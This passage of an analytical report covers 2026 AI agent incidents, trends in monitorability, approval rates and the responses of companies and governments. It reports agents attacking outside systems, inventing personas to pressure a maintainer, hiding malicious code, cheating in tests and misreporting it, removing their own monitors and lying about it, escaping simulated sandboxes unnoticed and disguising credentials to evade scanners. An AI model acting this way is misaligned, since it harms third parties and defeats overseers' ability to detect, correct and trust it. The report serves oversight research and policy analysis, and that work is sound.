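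Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google and Meta, like Anthropic, traced their incidents to test environments that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. One of Meta's models exploited a weakness in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems. The testing firm Irregular made the mistake in Meta's case, Anthropic's case and a second OpenAI case. The incidents show that models from different companies will attack real systems when they can reach them from a test environment, but they are not independent, because one firm's mistakes account for several of them.

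Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity test 122 times, deliberately giving the agents internet access. It used seven models with some of their safeguards switched off. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions.

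In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when somebody pointed out the malicious code, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer still refused to accept the code. The experiments on persuasion had not tested whether an AI could talk someone into breaking a security rule, but this agent tried to do so in a real project without being instructed to. A single refusal is little evidence about how often such attempts would fail.

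AISI noticed the incident on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving its systems, and contained it within about an hour. The agent's clumsy attempt to get around a block helped ordinary network security catch it. AISI had not been monitoring the tests in real time, but it added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its testing, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This was still probably the fastest of these detections. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that the testers and companies took at least several days to notice each incident, and in some cases weeks or months.

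Some of the 19 actions may not have been misbehaviour, because AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world. Anthropic's later review makes such a misunderstanding a less likely explanation for the worst case. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it very hard to turn Mythos 5 away from the attack, even after telling the model that the developers were real people.

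Smaller violations are common in such tests. AISI looked for cheating by five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found it in 7.8% to 14.1% of each model's 475 runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats these percentages as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cheating. The more capable models did not clearly cheat more often. When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything forbidden, they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases.

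METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 incidents from tests and real use. Of these, 18 come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from unnamed companies. METR had found more than 100 instances of cheating in its tests but included only the most interesting. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's documents, probably because Anthropic publishes so much. The catalogue shows what agents do but can't be used to estimate how often they do it.

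METR observes that none of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that had succeeded in either would have been much less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or did not report.

### Whether agents are becoming harder to monitor

In May 2026, AISI researcher Jordan Taylor gave the personal view that people could usually catch AIs that deliberately did bad things. By December the outlook had worsened. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from tests of unreleased models that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some weakened faster than AISI had expected.

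One of those properties is that models have to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. In the spring, METR had found it reassuring that no company's best model could do long reasoning without writing it down. A 40-minute mathematics problem is still much shorter than weeks of covert work, but the length of the problems models can solve without written working is increasing quickly.

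Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The test measured whether models can do this, and AISI has no figures on how often they do it in real use without being told to.

AISI also told models to break out of a simulated test environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected environment, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. For a newer model, whose maker AISI did not name, it was 32%, so the rate has not risen steadily.

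The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused. It escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% is the better guide to D, because D is about systems that do try to escape. The refusals are evidence about T, at least for a model that someone has ordered to escape.

It is a pessimistic guide, because companies can let monitors read the chain of thought as well as the actions. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read this text did much better than those that saw only actions. AISI's monitor also caught nearly all of the attempts that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. But if models need to write out less of their reasoning, monitors that read it will lose some of that advantage. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reported that their newest models are harder to monitor than earlier ones.

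In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. This does not mean it behaved differently as a result, but testers can rarely assume that a model believed the situation was real.

### Comparing tests with real use

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models. The study compared how they behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. People usually fear the opposite, that a model which recognises a test will behave better in it than in real work.

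The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test runs and in 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones. Their beliefs about the test's purpose mattered more. They respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the warning might be an instruction planted by an attacker, which a good agent should ignore.

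Those figures could be due to some other difference between the runs, so Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the evaluation's real purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose lowered it. This is good evidence that the purpose a model assumes affects its behaviour.

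An experiment published a week later suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat, and sometimes told them that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Telling them this cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work tentative because it took only a couple of days.

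The two results are compatible. The line peralice added told the model that someone was measuring its behaviour, a strong hint about the test's purpose. A model that understands what testers want can give it to them, and one that misunderstands can fail the test even if it would behave well in real work. Tests may therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accepts.

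The OpenAI study is a reason for more caution about predicting bad behaviour in use from bad test results, but it is weaker evidence that real use is safe. The test cases and real cases matched only roughly, and all concerned warnings in coding work. The success rate in real use also depends on detection, because an agent that ignored a warning without leaving a sign in the logs would count as a success.

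### How to measure the detection rate

An outside auditor could extend the unannounced test suggested earlier for rogue deployments by planting many harmless examples of misbehaviour and counting how many a company catches. The auditor knows how many were planted, so they don't have to estimate how many were missed.

The number of planted cases limits what the auditor can conclude. If the monitor catches all n independent cases, its true miss rate is probably below about 3/n. In the earlier example, defenders facing ten attempts needed to detect each one about 99.5% of the time. To show that a monitor is that reliable, an auditor would have to plant about 600 cases, and the monitor would have to catch them all.

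The test cases also have to resemble real misbehaviour. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. A company could honestly publish either figure, so an auditor should use several independent sources of test cases and report the worst result along with the average.

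Random samples of real use avoid this problem because nobody has to invent the cases. Suppose auditors closely read 5,000 randomly chosen sessions and find severe misbehaviour in 95 of them, or 1.9%. If the company's monitor flagged 57 of those 95, its detection rate is about 60%. If the monitor found 1,140 genuine cases in 100,000 sessions, the true total in those sessions is about 1,140 / 0.6 = 1,900.

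This is also capture-recapture, but it avoids the method's main weakness. The auditors choose sessions at random, so cases that are hard to detect are as likely to be sampled as easy ones. The estimate is still too low if the auditors miss cases, which is a real danger when an expert needs days to check an agent's work.

Sampling works well for behaviour that occurs in one session in fifty, but badly for rare events. If an agent tried to start a rogue deployment in one session out of a million, a sample of 5,000 sessions would almost certainly contain no example, and auditors would have to rely on planted cases. They would also need permission to read private work, though anonymised records, which OpenAI used to compare tests with real use, may be good enough for many kinds of misbehaviour.

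Comparing results between companies would require a common definition of misbehaviour. In October 2026, three US government agencies proposed one for the most serious cases. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that they define a *control incident* as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without anyone directing it to. The agencies' proposed practices are voluntary, and the article argues for a shared format that would also record near misses. Records in that format could be compared across organisations.

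An audited detection rate should matter to both sides of the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on monitoring to keep the detection rate, D, high. With the earlier illustrative values for the other factors (A = 0.8, T = 0.3 and S = 0.9), lowering D from 90% to 60% would raise the risk from a single attempt from 4.6% to about 11%. A rate above 99% on varied, well-hidden cases would give people who expect a takeover good reason to lower their estimates, though it would be weaker evidence about systems much better at hiding misbehaviour than whoever planted the cases.

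## How companies and governments responded to the 2026 incidents

A misbehaving agent can keep doing damage after people detect it, until someone stops it, and other organisations cannot learn from the case until they hear about it. Four delays are therefore worth measuring: from the act until the agent's operator notices, from then until containment, from containment to disclosure, and from disclosure to a changed rule. Noticing sooner raises D (detection in time), and containing the agent sooner raises S (stopping the attempt). Disclosure and new rules matter mostly for later attempts. Carlsmith expected a serious incident to lead to product recalls and new laws, and the months since July 2026 have been an early test of that.

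### The four delays in 2026

| Incident | Act to notice | Notice to containment | Containment to disclosure | Disclosure to changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki (May) | 28 days | 1 day | 74 days | 12 days |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face (July) | 9 days | 3 days | −2 days | 28 days |
| Agents in AISI's test act against outsiders (July) | up to 3 days | about 1 hour | up to 7 days | no date given |
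| An OpenAI agent removes its own monitor (October) | no date given | no date given | 14 days after notice | none by 20 October |

For the attack on Hugging Face, the date of notice is 20 July, when OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, and the date of containment is 23 July, when it reported that the whole model family was shut down. The figure of −2 is negative because OpenAI told the public before it had finished containing the agents.

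The dates for the wiki incident are less certain. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how agents working on timed web-search tasks used DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned site for German software developers, to share answers and ways around their restrictions. They made their first successful edit on 24 May and left about 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. A volunteer moderator noticed in June and began deleting the posts, and the agents put up backup pages. Visitors from OpenAI's network, browsing as a person would, first appeared on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. The table uses 21 June as the date OpenAI noticed, though someone there may have known earlier.

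OpenAI did not publicly mention the wiki until outside researchers published the story on 4 September. It later explained that it had treated misalignment mainly as a research question, to be covered in research publications, but had handled the attack on Hugging Face through its security incident process. This difference in classification delayed disclosure by more than two months.

If OpenAI had described the wiki episode as soon as the editing stopped, other companies would have had 19 days' warning before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That might not have helped much, since the agents did not have to break into the wiki, which anyone could edit. A more specific warning sign came on 26 May, when, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents found six Hugging Face access keys exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. But OpenAI may have discovered this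 only when it reviewed its records after the attack.

### Telling the public

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a voluntary procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six cases, the oldest from October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, a model that couldn't find the information it needed uploaded a file to the internet and cited that file as its source.

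Any OpenAI employee can now report a possible incident to the safety and alignment teams, who decide whether to make it public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but set no deadline for complex cases. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) adds that the attack on Hugging Face would have counted as complex, so the framework sets no deadline for disclosing incidents that serious.

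In October OpenAI disclosed a case that fits the new targets. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that was moving a program to a new system, removed the program's connection to a monitor, and then told the user it had not. OpenAI discovered this on 6 October and published it on 20 October, ten weekdays later. This is better evidence of a change in habits than OpenAI's quick statement in July, which came after Hugging Face had told the public about the attack and gone to the police.

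OpenAI has also been notifying the organisations its agents affected. Business Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that the company is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for such cases and expects the work to take months. It notifies an organisation when a model may have got past security controls, made an online service less available or otherwise harmed a website, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. OpenAI generally withholds the organisations' names, so the public learns them only if the organisations come forward or someone leaks them. It has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*.

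The broadest figure for disclosure delays comes from Manifold Security, which sells security for AI agents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold collected 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 and found a median of 70 days between an agent's first harmful action and a company's disclosure of it. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% named the exact model and version.

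This is a vendor's count, and Manifold benefits if customers worry about rogue agents. The method also has biases in both directions. A list made in October leaves out any August incident that a company won't disclose until next spring, which makes the median too low. But several companies searched their old records after July and published what they found, which added unusually long delays. The 70 days cover the first three delays together. The same total was 10 days for the attack on Hugging Face and 103 for the wiki.

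### What the companies changed

OpenAI changed its monitoring rules on 18 August, four weeks after it disclosed its part in the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If the alert is severe, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, which is a substantial amount for a company short of chips.

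On 19 July, the alert came about two hours and 40 minutes before agents read OpenAI's stored secrets. If staff had treated it as severe and followed the new rule, they would have paused the test more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But the 30-minute target applies only after the monitoring system detects something, so it doesn't help with misbehaviour the system misses. In October OpenAI also reported several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*.

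For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and it put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. Its Preparedness Framework had arguably required more, because it promised to "halt further development" of any model with critical hacking ability until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Platformer asked OpenAI in July whether this promise applied to the model behind the attack, but OpenAI did not respond (*A big week for AI denialism*). On 7 August, OpenAI decided that a different model, Astra, might have this ability. It kept many Astra projects paused but let others continue under stricter security, and said it would revise the framework. These restrictions may well satisfy the original promise, but nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to decide whether they did.

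Outsiders have since gained more access. After the attack, METR asked that investigators be allowed to rerun the models involved, interview staff and search training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would place assessors inside the company. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. Assessors inside a company could shorten the delay before disclosure, because they may hear of an incident before the company has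 decided what to say. But they are there at the company's invitation, which it could withdraw.

Anthropic announced its most expensive response on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

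The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is probably this small because Anthropic continues its smaller experiments during the delay and its competitors do not have to wait. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to close security gaps, because that would raise D and S even if the next dangerous model arrived almost on schedule.

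### What the law requires companies to report

| Rules | What a company has to report | Deadline | Models used only inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, to the state | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Covered |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Probably not covered |
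| OpenAI's framework (voluntary) | Cases that OpenAI selects, to the public | 6 or 12 business days, or none | Covered |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, whether or not the company has released them, which makes it the stronger law for misbehaviour during testing. But it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

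The attack on Hugging Face met none of these conditions. The law has one more category, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents falsified records to fool a scorer, and ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception, so a lawyer could argue either way. The wiki episode would be even harder to fit into the definition. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, so a company could meet the 15-day deadline without the public learning anything.

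The EU's rules have the opposite weakness. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act gives companies two to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the Act's duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market, and the model that carried out most of the attack was never for sale. The AI Office might argue that the law applies because a few of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, though OpenAI was using it in an internal test.

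### Governments since July

American authorities have mostly used powers they already had. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, began investigating in the summer and confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. It asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false promises about safety. That power does not obviously let it require a company to monitor its internal tests. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general also sent a subpoena.

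Congress has been slower to respond. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter on 28 July asking the US government to act, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), but Congress had passed no law in response by early December. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) describes a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating, which would let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, which makes strong legislation much more likely, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). President Trump would still have to sign any bill, and he has urged the industry to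 police itself.

In September, a British parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles first, and on 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would include human oversight and the disclosure of incidents. Britain will promote it as president of the G20 in 2027. A week before Burnham's proposal, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year.

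Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had already signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the document sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

### Response times and the speed of AI progress

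METR reported in November that the length of task AI agents can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, task length grows during a delay of d days by a factor of

2^(d/110).

| Delay | Days | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's deadline for a report | 15 | 10% |
| Attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's new monitoring rules | 38 | 27% |
| Manifold's median from act to disclosure | 70 | 55% |
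| First wiki edit to OpenAI's reporting framework | 115 | 106% |
| The year Guterres proposed for a global framework | 365 | about tenfold |

The comparison shows which responses can keep up, although task length doesn't measure danger, and agents that can work ten times longer are not necessarily ten times better at hiding. OpenAI changed its monitoring while the agents it had studied were still roughly current. Governments that take a year or more will be writing rules for agents that don't exist yet. They would do better to tie duties to a level of ability than to particular models, as OpenAI did when it applied its monitoring rule to every model at least as capable as Sol.

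People who trust institutions to adapt can point to how quickly the companies responded. Within seven weeks of the attack, OpenAI had published a detailed and often embarrassing account of it, accepted an outside investigation and begun paying for much more monitoring. Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI's disclosure and published the break-ins it found. Both companies then let in resident assessors, and Anthropic delayed a training run even though no incident had forced it to. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on organisations learning from early failures in roughly this way.

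Critics can reply that the companies responded mainly to what outsiders could already see. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and independent researchers exposed the wiki. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet in May but had not changed the rules. Nearly every improvement since then is also voluntary, so a company that falls behind its competitors could cut its monitoring budget or shorten a delay, and no law described here would clearly forbid it.

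The critics have the better case about governments, which have so far investigated and proposed much more than they have required. Lawmaking has been slow, but the US government can act quickly when it chooses to, as it did in June when it ordered the withdrawal of two of Anthropic's models. The evidence about companies is more mixed, because no public scandal forced the October disclosure or Anthropic's delay.

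This record should modestly raise estimates of S for visible incidents at companies that have already had a scare. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that leaves only faint signs, like those OpenAI's staff saw in May. A more informative case would be a serious incident that a company found itself, could have kept quiet, and disclosed within a few weeks even though its own rules set no deadline.

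## Human approval as agents take on more work

Most of the company responses to the 2026 incidents came after an agent had done something harmful. An approval step comes earlier, because the agent has to ask a person before it acts and the person can say no. That should raise S, the chance that people stop an attempt, and lower H, the chance that they hand over control without one. It does neither unless the step is a real veto point, which means that:

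- the person can see what the agent is about to do and what is likely to follow;
- they have time to think about it;
- they know enough to judge it;
- refusing does not cost them a deadline or a job;
- they do sometimes refuse, and the agent then stops.

Refusals are the easiest of these to count. If people never refuse a request, either every request deserved approval or people have stopped evaluating them, and the count alone does not show which.

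### What people approve

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for approval before each action by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole jobs, so they were willing to refuse it. Plans may be easier to judge because they arrive once, in ordinary language, and users know what they wanted, whereas a command is a line of code that may be the fortieth request of the afternoon.

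About 62% of users had at some point turned off approval requests or told Claude to stop asking about typed system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off.

A 97% approval rate could be appropriate if nearly all the commands were harmless. To test whether people refuse dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

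The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users are probably more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a low figure, because it was about to replace the requests with automatic checks. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, since the testers had as little at stake at the start of a session as at the end.

Approving every action would fail even with better reviewers, as a simple calculation shows. Let d be the share of actions that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer catches, and n the number of actions. The chance that the reviewer lets at least one dangerous action through is

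1 − (1 − d × (1 − c))ⁿ.

Suppose that one action in 10,000 is dangerous, that the reviewer catches 13.6% of those, and that each check takes ten seconds.

| Actions a day | Time spent checking | Chance of approving a dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 minutes | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 8% |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 58% |

A reviewer who caught 90% would reduce the last figure to about 10%, but would still need 28 hours a day to do the checking. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, but the volume is plausible. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's own research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. At five seconds each, checking them would take about 1.4 million hours, which is a month's work for about 8,700 people, and Anthropic has a little over 3,500 employees.

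People also pay less attention when danger is rare. Inc. Russia cites a Drexel University professor who calls this a hidden risk of adopting AI. A system may work reliably for months, so employees learn that checking it rarely changes anything. When it fails, their employer still expects them to step in and take the blame.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it 750 times. Users with only about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages), while experienced users interrupted in about 9%. Anthropic concludes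 that experienced users supervise differently rather than having stopped, and that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters.

This is a reasonable reading, but the interruptions are weak evidence of safety. In about a third of them, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping something dangerous was not a common reason. Experienced users may also give Claude bigger jobs, which lead to longer turns and more chances to interrupt.

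Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened slightly. Among customers who built their own agents on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones.

Claude stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions give people extra chances to say no, but only if the agent chooses to ask, and an agent trying to gain control would have no reason to do so.

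Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in *auto mode*, in which software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. The user learns of a block if Claude cannot find another way forward, and Claude Code resumes asking for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In October Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

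Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, far more than the testers did. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that it is better than constant requests for approval but points to the 11% it did not block. He describes an attack in which the agent runs an ordinary-looking command to fetch files for a test, and the program it downloads steals the user's data. A person reading that command would see nothing wrong with it either. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

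### Long tasks made of acceptable steps

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what went wrong when OpenAI staff used a model built to work alone for very long periods. Many safety controls judge one action at a time and either allow it, block it or ask the user. OpenAI explains that each step of a long task can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome the user would never have approved.

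In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to publish them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then published the results there. OpenAI withdrew the post quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that an automatic scanner would not recognise it, and wrote openly that this was its purpose.

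Earlier models usually gave up when they met such a barrier and went back to the user, who could then decide what to do. This worked as a veto point, although nobody had designed it as one. A more persistent model removes that veto point even if the approval rules stay the same.

OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause the work to ask the user to look more closely. Users are better placed to answer this request than to approve a single command, because judging where a task is heading takes less specialised knowledge. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them and missed only minor ones. However, OpenAI's staff already knew about the replayed failures, and the user still has to read the warning carefully.

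### AI research

Approval matters most in AI research itself, because a mistake that people miss there can affect the next model. On 30 November 2026 the British government published a letter to the prime minister from the directors of the AI Security Institute, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Inc. Russia summarises its figures:

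| | Early 2026 | August or later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks in which Claude did most of the work | under 1% | 26% |
| Agent work that the average OpenAI researcher directs each day | about half an eight-hour day | almost six eight-hour days |

If an OpenAI researcher spent the whole day checking agents' work, the time they would have to check each hour of it has fallen from two hours to ten minutes. In practice they have less, since they also have to decide what the agents should do. De Zoete and Burnikell warn that when AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to give the checking to other AI systems. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they see no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable models.

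Anthropic's 26% figure is the share of its AI R&D work in which Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. The figure does not measure how well people supervised. Anthropic found no area of its AI research in which Claude worked fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work carries its own risk. Moderate errors would not reverse the large rise since February, though a change in how staff record their work could account for some of it.

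People still make many of the important choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 coding sessions up to April 2026, users typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's study of Anthropic found that human researchers were still in control in October, but also found signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also calls humans "still central" to AI development. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of research tasks lasting a few hours, so researchers have a good reason to check the results, though they will have less reason as the agents improve.

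Companies also have a growing incentive to remove people from the process. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study of its own staff, in which agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a human. Instant answers would cut the sessions to a fifth of their length, though the company would gain less than that, because a person can work with one agent while others wait. But by August employees' agents were working six times as many hours as the employees, and Anthropic estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced.

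Anthropic now argues for a legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself, so that humans stay involved. White (2026) repeated this argument to a House of Commons committee on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. In the same letter, White refused to give the committee the evidence that Anthropic had removed from METR's report, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Such a limit would protect the time people need for real approval, but members of parliament would still lack the information to judge whether it was working.

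### Meta and Amazon

An AI agent can act without asking for approval, as one did at Meta in March 2026 in an incident first reported by The Information. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked the agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without asking the engineer first. The employee followed its bad advice, which exposed a large amount of company and user data for about two hours to engineers who had no permission to see it. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data.

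Two people could have prevented this. The engineer probably knew enough to question the answer but never got the chance. The employee had the time and freedom to ignore the advice, but had asked because they didn't know the answer. Because a human took the harmful action, a company that counted only agents' actions would have recorded just an unauthorised forum post.

The same month, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had suffered a series of outages and would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for changes made with AI. Amazon disputed parts of this account, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code had caused none of them.

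A rule like this improves the reviewer's competence and freedom, because senior engineers are more likely to recognise a bad change and can refuse a junior colleague with little risk to themselves. But they may not have enough time. If a senior engineer checks the work of eight colleagues who each make two changes a day, and each check takes 15 minutes, reviewing takes four hours a day. Inc. Russia reports that the number of code changes per engineer at Anthropic rose fivefold in six months. After a similar rise, the senior engineer would need 20 hours a day and would have to skim. Human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Amazon could show whether its reviewers were still deciding which changes to approve by publishing the share they send back and whether that share falls on busy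 days.

### Weapons

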